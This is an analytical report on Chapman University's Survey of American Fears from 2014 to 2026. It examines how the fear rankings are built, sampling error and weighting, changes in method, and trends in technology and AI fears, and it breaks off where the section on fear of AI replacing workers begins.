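# Technology and AI fears in Chapman University's Survey of American Fears, 2014 to 2026

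## How the survey measures fear

In October 2026, Chapman University in Orange, California, published the twelfth edition of its Survey of American Fears, a poll of US adults. AI appeared among the ten most common fears for the first time. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third and harm from AI to the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Americans may have become more afraid of AI, or the researchers may have asked about it differently.

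Ayhan (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, reports that the Chapman researchers added separate questions on fears of AI for the first time in 2026. In 2025, only one item (a single fear that people rate) named AI, and it concerned jobs. Opinion may also have changed, but checking this requires knowing how the researchers turn people's answers into a ranked list.

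### Who runs the survey, and when

The sociologist Christopher Bader leads the research. Chapman's Earl Babbie Research Center and Henley Social Sciences Research Laboratory work on it with the university's Wilkinson College, according to Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025). Students help write the questions and analyse the results. An outside research company conducts the interviews. This was GfK at first and has been SSRS since the fourth wave, or edition, of the survey.

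Chapman began the survey in 2014. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025), written for SSRS, gives the survey's main purpose as collecting yearly data on Americans' fears, the characteristics of the people who hold them, and how those fears relate to other attitudes and behaviour. The questionnaire also covers religion, voting and news habits, so the ranking that makes the news each autumn is only one of its products.

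Interviews usually take place in spring, with results published in the fall (Chapman University, 2025). The team skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and moved the next wave forward to January 2021 to fill part of the gap. Results tend to come out a few days before Halloween, and Mouchard, in *Survey finds Americans more afraid today than at any time in recent*, compares the release to a social-science Groundhog Day.

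The delay of about six months affects how to read a headline about the survey. The 2026 answers date from April, so they cannot reflect anything that happened over the summer. Marketplace points out that local opposition to data centers hardened only after the interviews. Events at the time of the interviews may matter as much as the delay. The researchers linked a jump in environmental fears in 2017 to the news that spring, when the Trump administration was considering whether to leave the Paris climate agreement.

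From the start, the team wanted to compare results from year to year, but the first wave is an awkward baseline. *The Chapman Survey on American Fears*, a 2014 Chapman University web page, divides the results into "fears" and "concerns" and names walking alone at night as the country's number one fear. Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015) reports that only 16.4% of respondents feared walking alone at night, while 58.0% feared corrupt officials. A change in public mood is unlikely to explain such a large fall from first place in one year, so the second wave is a safer baseline for comparing ranks. Corrupt officials have ranked first in every wave since.

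### From four answers to a ranking

The core question is "How afraid are you of the following?" For each item in a block, respondents choose "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid". The scale has no neutral middle and no "don't know", but respondents may leave an item blank. A few items on money and health, such as unemployment, also offer "doesn't apply to me".

The 2025 questionnaire lists 67 fears. Five of them form the technology block: AI replacing people in the workforce, technology the respondent does not understand, cyber-terrorism, corporate tracking of personal data, and government tracking of personal data. The software shuffles the order within that block for each respondent.

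GfK (2016) put the technology items under the same question in the third wave. Other blocks have changed more. The 2016 question about fear of environmental issues included the words "impacting your life", but the 2025 version does not.

Chapman calculates each item's fear share by adding the percentages of people who answered "afraid" and "very afraid". People who answered "slightly afraid" or reported no fear are not counted. Chapman then ranks the items from the highest fear share to the lowest. In 2026, the fear share was 51.9% for AI harming the political process and 49.7% for AI hurting the economy, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article on the results.

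Respondents never compare one fear with another. In the fourth wave, people said only how afraid they were of each item, as Ingraham (2017) noted in *This is what Americans are afraid of most*. Pacific Standard's *What America Fears* had already warned in 2015 against reading too much into rankings that compare "apples and oranges".

Press reports often treat the ranks as direct comparisons between fears anyway. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting*, concludes that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis for someone close to them. The survey asked about a loved one becoming seriously ill, which includes much more than terminal illness. That item had a fear share of 51.8%, and the gap to the AI and politics item is a tenth of a percentage point, or about one of the 1,221 respondents. AI hurting the economy ranked below both the illness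 and the death of loved ones. Each person rated each item separately, so the figures would look the same even if every respondent who feared both AI and a loved one's illness feared the illness far more.

A fear share also doesn't show how strong a fear is. For example, suppose the same 100 people rate two invented items on a scale from 1 ("not afraid") to 4 ("very afraid").

| | Very afraid (4) | Afraid (3) | Slightly afraid (2) | Not afraid (1) | Fear share | Average score |
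|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 42 | 8 | 40 | 52% | 2.22 |
| Item B | 30 | 18 | 42 | 10 | 48% | 2.68 |

Item A ranks higher by fear share, because 52 people chose one of the top two answers, against 48 for item B. But three times as many people are very afraid of item B, only ten are not afraid of it, and its average score is well above that of item A. Both measures are valid. The fear share counts the people who chose one of the top two answers, while the average uses the whole scale but assumes that each step on it is the same size.

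Chapman has used averages too. In 2015 it sorted its 88 fears into ten "domains" and published a mean score for each on the scale from 1 to 4. Man-made disasters came first with 2.15 and technology second with 2.07, just ahead of government with 2.06. All three scores lie close to 2, the value for "slightly afraid". Government corruption was by far the most common single fear that year, but its domain also contained milder worries such as drones, and these pulled the average down. A domain score thus depends on which items the researchers place in the domain. (Anyone who wants to compute such averages from the 2025 data has to reverse the codes first, since the questionnaire gives "very afraid" a 1 and "not afraid" a 4.)

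### The top-ten cutoff

To enter the top ten, an item needs a higher fear share than the item that would otherwise rank tenth. This top-ten cutoff varies a great deal from wave to wave.

| Wave | Item in tenth place | Fear share |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Credit card fraud | 36.9% |
| 2024 | Biological warfare | 52.5% |
| 2025 | Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% |
| 2026 | Terrorist attack | 47.3% |

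Both AI items were in the top ten in 2026, with fear shares of 51.9% and 49.7%. The same shares would have put both outside the top ten in 2024 and 2025, based on the figures in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) and *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025). In 2015, a fear share of 40% would have been enough for seventh place.

The cutoff fell by 5.4 points between 2025 and 2026 because several older fears became less common. Fear of economic or financial collapse, for instance, fell from 58.2% to 50.6%. The new AI items cannot have caused the drop, since adding items to the list can only raise the cutoff or leave it unchanged. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist quoted by Tangermann, cautions that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story" and says many fears were lower in 2026.

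A fear can keep its rank while the share of people who report it changes. The death of loved ones ranked fifth in 2025 with 55.3% and tied for fifth in 2026 with 50.6%. A fear can also fall in rank while its share stays about the same. Terrorism, the death of loved ones and restrictions on guns all dropped out of the top ten in 2017, but Ingraham compared the 2016 and 2017 lists and found that about as many people feared them as the year before. Other fears had overtaken them, including some that were new to the questionnaire. The Trump administration's health care plans entered the list in second place, and 48% of respondents feared North Korea's nuclear ambitions, which were also missing from the 2016 list.

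How researchers divide a subject into items also affects how often it appears among the top fears. The 2024 survey had separate items on Russia and North Korea using nuclear weapons, and both ranked in the top ten, where a single item could have taken only one place. AI had one item of its own in 2025 and several in 2026, which gave it more chances to rank near the top regardless of what people thought of it.

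### Margin of error and weighting

Fear shares are a better guide to change than ranks, but they vary slightly from sample to sample. The 2025 survey had 1,015 respondents and a margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points. This means that if SSRS drew 100 samples by the same method, about 95 of them would give a figure within 3.6 points of the true one.

For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers, the calculation needs only the sample size *n* and the percentage itself. Written as a proportion *p*, the margin at 95% confidence is

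1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *n* at 1,015 and *p* at 0.5, which gives the widest margin, the result is 0.031, or about ±3.1 points. Weighting adds the remaining half point in the published figure.

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. If adults without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 50% of a sample, each of them gets a weight of 1.2 and everyone else gets 0.8.

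SSRS weights the responses in several stages. It first corrects for unequal chances of selection. For example, it recruits one adult per address, so a person who lives with three other adults was less likely to be selected than someone who lives alone, and gets more weight. It then adjusts for people who declined to join the company's panel or later left it, and for adults who are not online. Next, it compares the sample with population figures on age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party and other traits. It adjusts the weights to fit one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them fit at once, a procedure called raking. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights so that no single interview sways the result too much.

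This makes the sample more representative, but it also makes the estimates less steady, because the figures now lean more heavily on some people's answers. Rapoport and colleagues measure the loss with the design effect,

*n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)²,

where *w* is each respondent's weight. If everyone has the same weight, the result is exactly 1. The invented weights of 1.2 and 0.8 give 1.04. For the 2025 survey the design effect was 1.35, so the 1,015 interviews carried about as much information as 750 from a simple random sample. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect, about 1.16, and 3.1 times 1.16 gives the published 3.6.

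The margin of error of ±3.6 points applies to percentages near 50%. For a fear that only 10% of people share, the margin is about ±2.1 points. The margin is wider for a subgroup, such as young adults, than for the whole sample. It is also wider for a change between two waves, because both percentages have sampling error. If each has a margin of ±3.6 points, the margin for the difference is about ±5.1 points.

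By that standard, the 7.6-point drop in fear of economic collapse is very probably real. The rise in fear of another world war is less clear. In remarks that Ayhan translates, Bader says that this fear rose markedly in 2026, and its rank did go from sixth to second. But its fear share rose 2.7 points, from 55.3% to 58%, which sampling error alone could produce.

The margin of error covers only sampling. Rapoport and colleagues name other sources of error: who agrees to take part, how accurately people report their feelings, and how the questionnaire words its items. Wording is directly relevant to the results on AI. A margin of ±3.6 points applies to an item as worded and doesn't account for how the same people would have answered a different wording.

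## Sampling and fieldwork from 2014 to 2026

How a survey reaches people can also change its results. Chapman has changed research companies once, from GfK to SSRS in 2017. The companies have changed how they find respondents, when they interview them and how they weight the answers.

Both companies used a probability panel, a standing group of survey respondents recruited by random selection. The table's weighting column omits age, sex, education, race and region, which both companies adjusted for in every wave with a methods report. A dash means no source was found for that detail.

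| Wave | Interviews | Company | Main way of recruiting the panel | Mode and language | People | Other traits in the weighting | Margin of error | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2014) | — | GfK | — | — | about 1,500 | — | — | — |
| 2 (2015) | 16–25 May | GfK | — | English | 1,541 | — | — | 88 |
| 3 (2016) | 5–18 May | GfK | post | web, English | 1,511 | income, metropolitan area, internet access | ±3 | 79 |
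| 4 (2017) | 28 June–7 July | SSRS | telephone | web, English | 1,207 | telephone use | ±3.6 | 81 |
| 5 (2018) | 25 June–10 July | SSRS | telephone | web | 1,190 | — | ±3.9 | 94 |
| 6 (2019) | 7–26 August | SSRS | telephone | web, English | 1,219 | civic engagement | ±3.8 | 88 |
| 7 (2021) | January | SSRS | — | — | 1,035 | — | — | 95 |
| 8 (2022) | 5–15 April | SSRS | post | web, English | 1,020 | party, religion, voter registration, civic engagement, internet use, population density | ±4.0 | — |
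| 9 (2023) | — | SSRS | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 10 (2024) | 21 March–1 April | SSRS | post | web, English | 1,008 | as in 2022, plus home ownership and household size | ±4.0 | 85 |
| 11 (2025) | 24 March–8 April | SSRS | post | web, English | 1,015 | as in 2024 | ±3.6 | 67 |
| 12 (2026) | April | — | — | web | 1,221 | — | — | — |

The 2014 wave is hard to compare with later waves. Chapman University split it into "fears" and "concerns", but in 2015 the researchers gave every fear question the same four answer choices. Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most* (2015), the press release for the 2015 wave, warns against comparing the two years without consulting the researchers.

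Little is known about the 2023 wave except which company ran it. The survey's home page, Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?*, gives only general ranges of 1,000 to 1,200 people for samples and 3.5 to 4 points for margins of error. SSRS probably ran the 2026 wave too, but no source confirms it. With its 1,221 respondents, the 2026 margin would be about ±3.3 points if the weights varied as little as in 2025, and about ±3.6 if they varied as much as in 2024.

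### Conflicting dates and counts

Chapman's pages often give different interview dates from the companies. For 2015, its results post gives April and its press release gives 16–25 May. *America's Top Fears 2016* (Chapman University, 2016) also gives April, but GfK ran only a pre-test at the end of that month and did the main interviews in May. *America's Top Fears 2019* (Sheth, 2019) dates the survey to July, but SSRS did not send the first invitations until 7 August.

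Chapman linked environmental fears in 2017 to the debate over leaving the Paris climate agreement. Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2017* (2017) dates the interviews to May, when that debate was still open. But SSRS began interviewing on 28 June, after President Trump had announced the withdrawal on 1 June, so respondents were reacting to a decision he had already made. The survey usually runs in spring, but it ran in summer each year from 2017 to 2019.

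The number of items also varies by source. Chapman University's press release *What do Americans Fear Most?* (2016) mentions 65 fears, while that year's results post lists 79. The questionnaire GfK used supports the higher number. Chapman's 2017 list has 80 fears, but the questionnaire had 81. The list omits "being fooled by 'fake' news".

The number of fears in the survey fell from 95 in 2021 to 67 in 2025, and the median completion time fell from 24 minutes in 2017 to 12 minutes in 2025. Respondents may answer the later questions of a shorter survey more carefully because they are less tired, but the survey's data don't show how much difference this makes.

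### A new company and a new panel

GfK recruits its panel mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it gives households without internet a device and free access. For the 2016 wave it invited 2,669 panel members, and 57% of them completed the survey. The weights were mild, with a design effect of 1.14, which implies a margin of error of about ±2.7 points. Joyful Public Speaking's *In the 2016 Chapman Survey of American Fears public speaking was ranked* (2016), a post on a public speaking blog, quotes a similar figure of ±3 from Chapman.

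SSRS used a different method in 2017, according to *Methodology Report* (Rapoport, Leiby-Clark and Czyzewicz, 2017). The company already ran a national telephone survey that dialled random numbers. At the end of the interview it invited people with internet access, about 85% of the total, to join the panel, and about 45% of those agreed. It then sent the fear survey to 7,972 panel members, and 16% completed it.

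The 2017 survey excluded people without internet access, which could have affected the answers. SSRS adjusted for this by giving more weight to online respondents who resembled them in other ways. This method works if offline people have the same fears as similar people online. That is doubtful for technology, because people who stay off the internet may well be warier than average of technology they don't understand.

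The other difference is the low completion rate. Only about 8% of the people SSRS called answered the telephone survey. Multiplying 8%, 45% and 16% gives about 0.6%, so roughly six people took the fear survey for every thousand with internet access whom SSRS tried to reach by telephone. If anxious people were keener to answer, the percentages reporting each fear would be too high. But the opening screen mentioned only questions "on various topics", so the subject probably attracted few of them.

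SSRS also screened more strictly for careless answers. It discarded 100 of the 1,307 completed questionnaires, most of them because the respondent had failed two of three attention checks, while GfK had kept all 1,511 the year before. A person who clicks at random chooses "afraid" or "very afraid" half the time, which inflates the percentages for rare fears but barely changes those near 50%. If anything, the stricter checks should have lowered the percentages for most fears in 2017.

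### Later changes at SSRS

In 2017 SSRS had to invite almost 8,000 members of its panel to get about 1,200 usable interviews for Chapman. Two years later it needed to invite only 2,438, because 53% of them completed the survey, according to *Methodology Report* (Rapoport and Berta, 2019). The gain was smaller than it looks, since fewer people were answering the telephone survey or agreeing to join the panel by then. The report puts the overall response rate at 1%.

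Until July 2019 SSRS recruited its panel entirely by telephone. It now recruits mainly by post, as GfK did, with some recruitment by telephone. *Methodology Report* (Rapoport and Kline, 2022) also lists more traits used for weighting, including political party, religion and voter registration. GfK in 2016 and SSRS in 2017 and 2019 did not adjust for party. Fears about gun restrictions, health care laws and climate change tend to divide Democrats from Republicans, so a sample with too many supporters of one party could have changed the results for those items without any change in opinion.

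The 2025 change mainly improved precision. SSRS began to give panel members with higher weights a better chance of being invited, which left less for the weighting to correct. Rapoport and colleagues report that the design effect fell from 1.69 in 2024 to 1.35 in 2025. The margin of error fell from ±4.0 to ±3.6 points, although the sample had only seven more respondents.

The survey used the web in every wave for which the mode is on record, and used the telephone only to recruit the panel. This matters because switching between telephone and web interviews can also change answers, as some people tell an interviewer less than they would enter on a screen. Respondents used mobile phones for 45% of interviews in 2017, even though that year's welcome screen recommended a computer or tablet, and for 62% in 2022.

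The missing 2020 wave leaves a gap of about 17 months, from August 2019 to January 2021. In that time the pandemic began, the country held a presidential election, and SSRS was changing its recruitment. A difference between the 2019 and 2021 results could come from any of these, and no wave in between helps separate them.

### The unweighted list of 2017

Chapman's complete list for 2017 is marked "Data are unweighted", so it shows the raw answers of the 1,207 respondents. The SSRS report for the same wave gives weighted results. Joyful Public Speaking's *What do the most Americans fear?* (2017) compared the two sets item by item. The blogger found many differences and attributed them to bad arithmetic.

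Weighting explains most of the differences better than addition errors do. The weighted figure is higher for 74 of the 80 items on Chapman's list, whereas such errors would raise some figures and lower others. SSRS noted that panel members with less education were less likely to respond. If they were also more fearful, weighting would raise the percentage of people reporting fear across the list.

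Cyberterrorism is an exception, at 39.1% on Chapman's 2017 list but 47.9% when weighted. This gap of 8.8 points is by far the largest for any item, and the next largest is 4.9. The items directly above and below cyberterrorism on the list are also at 39.1%, so someone may have copied a figure into the wrong row. The weighted figure would have ranked cyberterrorism ninth instead of nineteenth. For the item on computers replacing workers, the published share is 25.3% and the weighted share is 28.0%.

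This affects trends as well as ranks. The published top-ten cutoff rose by 8 points between 2017 and 2018, but the rise is 6.1 points if the weighted figure is used for 2017. If the 2018 list is weighted, about a quarter of the published rise came from comparing an unweighted figure with a weighted one.

### Did Americans become more afraid?

Sheth looked at the top ten fears from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that "Americans are becoming more afraid." The shares of respondents reporting fear did rise steeply over those years.

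| Wave | First place | Tenth place | Known changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58.0% | 36.9% | same four answers for all fears |
| 2016 | 60.6% | 35.5% | fewer items |
| 2017 (published) | 74.5% | 44.9% | new company, panel and weighting; new wording for environmental items |
| 2017 (weighted) | 74.1% | 46.8% | as above |
| 2018 | 73.6% | 52.9% | more items |
| 2019 | 77.2% | 55.7% | fewer items |
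| 2024 | — | 52.5% | since 2019: recruitment mainly by post, weighting by party |
| 2025 | 69.1% | 52.7% | new way of choosing people from the panel; fewer items |

The range hardly moved between the two GfK waves of 2015 and 2016, then jumped the year SSRS took over. The weighted cutoff for 2017 was 11.3 points above the 2016 cutoff, but not all of that increase is like-for-like.

Part of the change in the top ten fears between 2016 and 2017 comes from the questionnaire. In 2017 Chapman dropped the words "impacting your life" from the environmental question. Someone who lives far from the coast might fear the pollution of the oceans without expecting it to affect them. No environmental item made the top ten in 2016, when the tenth-ranked fear stood at 35.5%, so fear of polluted oceans, rivers and lakes rose from at most that level to 54.0% in 2017. The researchers' political explanation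 may be partly right, but the wording changed at the same time. The items on the Republican health care bill and North Korea's nuclear weapons were also new in 2017.

Without the environmental items and the two new ones, the tenth most common fear in 2017 would have been the death of loved ones, at 42.1%, still 6.6 points above the 2016 cutoff. Fear of corrupt officials rose by 13.5 points and fear of not having enough money by 11.5, while fear of a terrorist attack rose by only 3.1 and fear of Obamacare did not change. If people on the new panel had just been more willing to say they were afraid, all four should have risen. The uneven pattern fits Chapman's political explanation better, although a different balance of Democrats and Republicans in the new sample could have produced something similar.

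The next two years are harder to explain, because Chapman kept the same company and panel, yet the rise spread to almost every fear. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018) and the lists for the neighbouring years show some very large changes in personal fears.

| Item | 2016 | 2017 (weighted) | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 60.6% | 74.1% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
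| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 35.9% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| Loved ones dying | 38.1% | 42.1% | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| Becoming seriously ill oneself | — | 26.9% | — | 51.3% |

Fear of becoming seriously ill almost doubled between 2017 and 2019, before anyone had heard of Covid-19. It is hard to think of an event that would explain this. The survey also has a block of 16 everyday fears and phobias, such as heights, needles, sharks, clowns and public speaking, which have little to do with the news. All 16 became more common between 2017 and 2019, and their average fear share went from 15.4% to 18.6%. (This assumes that Chapman weighted its 2019 list.)

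The 16 increases are not independent evidence, because the same respondents rated every item. An unusually anxious sample, a real increase in general anxiety or a change in the questionnaire could have raised them all. In 2017 the illness items came straight after seven questions about recent anxiety, such as trouble sleeping. In 2019 they followed questions about news habits, which came after questions about God, Satan and evil in the world. Such changes can affect answers, but the published results cannot show whether these did.

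Sheth's conclusion is therefore plausible for some fears in 2017, but much weaker as a claim about Americans in general. The rise also did not continue. The figure for the top-ranked fear was 8.1 points lower in 2025 than in 2019, and the figure for the tenth-ranked fear was 3 points lower.

The cutoff barely changed from 2024 to 2025, even though SSRS changed how it chose respondents and the list had 18 fewer items. The 2022 survey used much the same method, with similar recruitment and weighting, and interviews in spring. Trends in the technology items are therefore more reliable between 2022, 2024 and 2025 than across the change of company in 2017.

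## Fears of cyberterrorism, data tracking, robots and unfamiliar technology

Technology fears ranked near the top of the survey long before AI fears did. In the first wave, the main technology fears were about the internet. Chapman University (2014) placed identity theft second and safety on the internet third among that year's personal fears. Three of the top five items on its list of concerns were also about life online, with identity theft on the internet first, corporate surveillance of internet activity second and government surveillance fourth. Neither list includes robots or AI.

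### Eight technology items in 2015

The survey included robots and AI by 2015, when its technology domain had eight items. Three of the eight were among the top five fears, but none of those three was about robots or AI.

| Technology item in 2015 | Rank out of 88 | Fear share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberterrorism | 2 | 44.8% |
| Corporate tracking of personal data | 3 | 44.6% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 5 | 41.4% |
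| Robots replacing the workforce | 25 | 28.9% |
| Trusting artificial intelligence to do work | 34 | 25.8% |
| Robots | 38 | 23.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 40 (tied) | 22.2% |
| Technology I don't understand | 50 (tied) | 19.0% |

Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* (2015) notes that cyberterrorism has no agreed definition and could mean an attack on power grids, factories or Wall Street. Since the risk to any one person is small, the article suggests that this vagueness and the wide range of possible damage put cyberterrorism in second place. The 2015 results fit that explanation, as an attack on the electrical grid, listed as a separate item, had a fear share of only 29.8%.

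Data tracking was a more familiar problem. Brookings counts 629 US data breaches in 2015 up to late October, which exposed more than 175 million records. It also mentions Edward Snowden's 2013 release of secret documents on government surveillance, and quotes a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 91% of adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information. A year later, in a Chapman University release, Bader described the top fears of 2015 as "heavily based in economic and 'big brother' type issues".

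The technology domain ranked second in 2015, with a mean score of 2.07, because of its three items on cyberterrorism and data tracking. Those items had an average fear share of 43.6%, compared with 24.0% for the other five. Chapman published no mean scores for single items, but the other domains allow a rough estimate of how technology would have scored without those three. The crime items had an average fear share of 18.7% and a mean score of 1.72, and the natural disaster items had 27.5% and 1.95. On that pattern, the other five technology items would have had a mean score of about 1.86, and technology would have ranked sixth of the ten domains.

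### Robots and AI as general fears

Three of the 2015 items concerned artificial intelligence (AI) or robots without mentioning lost jobs: trusting AI to do work, robots, and AI. Each was a less common fear than heights (27.4%), and robots and AI also ranked below insects (25.5%). Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Stephen Hawking had expressed fears about AI by then, as Brookings notes, but most of the public did not share them.

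More specific items also drew more fear. In 2015, 22.2% of respondents feared "artificial intelligence" and 25.8% feared trusting it to do work, while 23.9% feared "robots" and 28.9% feared robots replacing the workforce. The same respondents rated all four items, so differences between samples cannot explain the gaps. The new AI items in 2026 each name a particular harm, and 51.9% of respondents feared harm to the political process. Because that item is more specific than the 2015 "artificial intelligence" item, the gap of almost 30 points between them does not measure how much fear of AI has grown.

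Chapman dropped all three items in 2016. Its results page for that year still gives "Artificial intelligence, robots, cyber-terrorism" as examples of technology questions, the same words as in 2015, but the page's list of 79 fears contains no item on AI or robots. The complete lists for 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025 have no general item on either. The survey has therefore measured how many Americans fear AI in general only once, in May 2015. The closest thing to a continuous series is the job-replacement item, which named robots in 2015, computers from 2016, and AI later.

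### Four series from 2015 to 2026

The other four technology items appear on every complete list from 2015 to 2025. They are cyberterrorism, the two kinds of data tracking, and technology the respondent doesn't understand. A dash in the table means that a figure is missing, not that Chapman dropped the item.

| Wave | Cyberterrorism | Corporate tracking | Government tracking | Technology I don't understand |
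|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 44.8% | 44.6% | 41.4% | 19.0% |
| 2016 | 30.7% | 28.7% | 33.1% | 15.7% |
| 2017 (published) | 39.1% | 36.7% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| 2017 (weighted) | 47.9% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| 2018 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 17.8% |
| 2019 | 59.2% | 52.4% | 50.0% | 21.7% |
| 2021 | 51.0% | — | — | — |
| 2022 | 49.3% | 47.6% | 45.2% | 18.7% |
| 2023 | 49.3% | — | — | — |
| 2024 | 58.3% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
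| 2025 | 55.9% | 50.7% | 52.7% | 25.9% |
| 2026 | at most 47.3% | — | 48.9% | — |

The two rows for 2017 give the unweighted shares from Chapman University (2017) and the weighted shares from Joyful Public Speaking. The choice between them matters only for cyberterrorism. The share of people who feared it rose by 13.4 points between 2017 and 2018 using the doubtful published unweighted figure, but by only 4.6 points using the weighted one. Sampling error alone could produce the smaller rise.

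Marketplace reports that Americans fear cyberterrorism less than AI's effects on politics or the economy, so the 2026 survey still included the item. Cyberterrorism is not in the top ten fears that Ayhan lists, so its 2026 figure was at most 47.3%, the figure for tenth place.

### Technology fears and the rest of the list

All four series were higher in 2025 than in 2015, but so were many fears unrelated to technology. The 2015 top ten contained three technology fears and seven others: corrupt officials, terrorist attacks, biological warfare, identity theft, economic collapse, not having enough money, and credit card fraud. All ten appear on each of the later complete lists, so the two groups can be compared over time.

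| Wave | Average of the three technology fears | Average of the seven other fears |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| 2016 | 30.8% | 40.9% |
| 2017 (weighted) | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| 2018 | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| 2019 | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| 2022 | 47.4% | 50.7% |
| 2024 | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| 2025 | 53.1% | 54.5% |

Within each wave, the same people rated both groups. A new panel or weighting method that made all answers more fearful would raise both columns, so the gap between them is more reliable than either column alone.

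From 2015 to 2025, the average for technology fears rose by 9.5 points and the average for the other fears by about 12. Since 2018 the two averages have risen and fallen together, never more than 4 points apart. Over the decade, then, Americans did not become more afraid of hackers and data collection than of other common threats.

The exception is 2016, when the technology average fell by almost 13 points and the other average by less than 2. Corporate tracking lost 15.9 points, cyberterrorism 14.1 and government tracking 8.3. Among comparable items outside technology, the largest fall was 6.1 points, for biological warfare. (Illness fell further, from 34.4% to 20.3%, but Chapman changed its label and added an item on the illness of loved ones, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.)

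GfK ran both waves, each in May, so a change of company or season cannot explain the fall. Bader saw a shift from "big brother" fears to fears about health and money. That may be right, but money worries rose by only 2.5 points, far too little to account for the fall in the technology items. Chapman had also removed three items from the technology questions and changed "robots" to "computers" in a fourth. This may have lowered the other ratings, since people who have just rated robots and AI may feel more anxious when they rate hackers. The published results cannot separate this effect from a real change in opinion.

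The year 2016 is also a misleading starting point because its figures were low. From 2016 to 2025, the technology fears rose by 22 points and the other fears by about 14, but from 2015 to 2025 the technology fears rose less than the others.

### Cyberterrorism after 2018

Fear of cyberterrorism has changed more sharply than fear of data tracking. It reached its highest recorded share, 59.2%, in 2019. Sheth describes 2019 as its first year in the top ten, although it had ranked second in 2015. She took the rise as a sign that Americans were becoming more afraid of crime in cyberspace, and noted that far fewer people feared a mass shooting (47.4%) or a nuclear attack (43.8%). The one-year rise of 6.7 points was more than sampling error would easily explain, but many other fears also rose in 2019, including fear of a terrorist attack, by 7.6 points.

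By January 2021 the share had dropped 8.2 points from its 2019 level, to 51.0%. The margin of error for the 2021 wave was ±3.9 points (Chapman University, 2021), which makes the margin for the change about ±5.4. The drop is therefore probably real, though SSRS also changed its recruitment between the two waves.

Fear of cyberterrorism stayed at 49.3% in 2022 and 2023, then rose 9 points to 58.3% in 2024, when it ranked third. Part of this was a general rise in fear. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears, Waves 9 and 10 Compared* (2024) shows smaller increases over the same year in fear of air pollution (6.1 points), break-ins (6) and biological warfare (3). The two data-tracking items rose by less than 3 points each between 2022 and 2024, so the public was not reacting to digital threats in general.

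In 2026, the share of respondents who feared cyberterrorism was at least 8.6 points lower than the year before, a larger fall than for corrupt officials (8 points) or economic collapse (7.6 points). Some respondents may have used the new AI items to express a worry they would once have recorded under cyberterrorism, although they could report both fears.

### Government and corporate tracking

The two tracking items differ only in who collects the data, and Americans fear both about equally. The gap between them was never larger than 4.4 points. More people feared tracking by companies in 2015, 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024, and more feared tracking by the government in 2016, 2017 and 2025.

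Fear of government tracking entered the top ten in 2025, when 52.7% of respondents reported it, up 4.8 points from 2024. The rise may be chance, because the margin of error for a change between those two waves is about ±5.4 points. In 2026 the share fell to 48.9%, but the fear moved up from tenth to eighth because several others fell further.

### Technology people don't understand

This item comes closest to measuring general unease about technology, and it has always been the least common of the technology fears. In 2025 it ranked 57th of 67, but its 25.9% share was its highest on any complete list, 7.2 points above the 18.7% in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2022* (2022).

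The increase coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but it is uncertain whether AI caused it, because everyday fears and phobias unrelated to AI also rose over those three years. Fear of needles rose by 6.3 points, fear of sharks by 5.6 and fear of flying by 5.3.

The item also doesn't specify a technology, so someone who thought of a smartphone in 2015 may have thought of a chatbot in 2025. A higher share could mean that unfamiliar technology frightens people more, or that more people now come across technology they don't understand.

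### Fear of misuse and fear of machines

In 2015, fears of cyberterrorism and data tracking were more common than fears of robots or AI, by an average of almost 20 percentage points. Cyberterrorism and data tracking both involve people or institutions using technology to harm or watch others, so Americans seem to have worried more about who was using the technology than about the technology itself.

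Chapman's descriptions of cyberterrorism support this reading. The researchers placed it under technology in 2015, while Sheth treated it as "devastating cybercrime" in 2019. In Popular Science's *Corrupt government officials, illness among the biggest fears of 2024*, Bader counted six fears of war or warfare in that year's top ten. Five of them are a world war, terrorist attacks, biological warfare, Russian nuclear weapons and North Korean nuclear weapons, so the sixth must be cyberterrorism.

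Government use of drones is a counterexample. The item involves both an institution and a machine, yet its share in 2015 was 20.4%, lower than for artificial intelligence. In 2025 it was 31.2%, compared with 52.7% for government tracking of personal data. How close the threat feels may matter as much as who is behind it. Almost everyone has personal data that a company or agency could collect, but few people have had a government drone overhead. AI was a distant prospect for most Americans in 2015, which could explain its low share just as well as a lack of fear of machines could.

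By 2025, fear of AI replacing people in the workforce had become almost as common as fear of corporate tracking. Its fear share was 49.2%, 1.5 points below that of corporate tracking.

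## Fear that robots, computers or AI will replace workers

Chapman asked about machines replacing workers in all ten waves from 2015 to 2025. This is the survey's longest record of a fear related to AI, but the item was about robots in 2015, computers from 2016 to 2023, and AI only from 2024.

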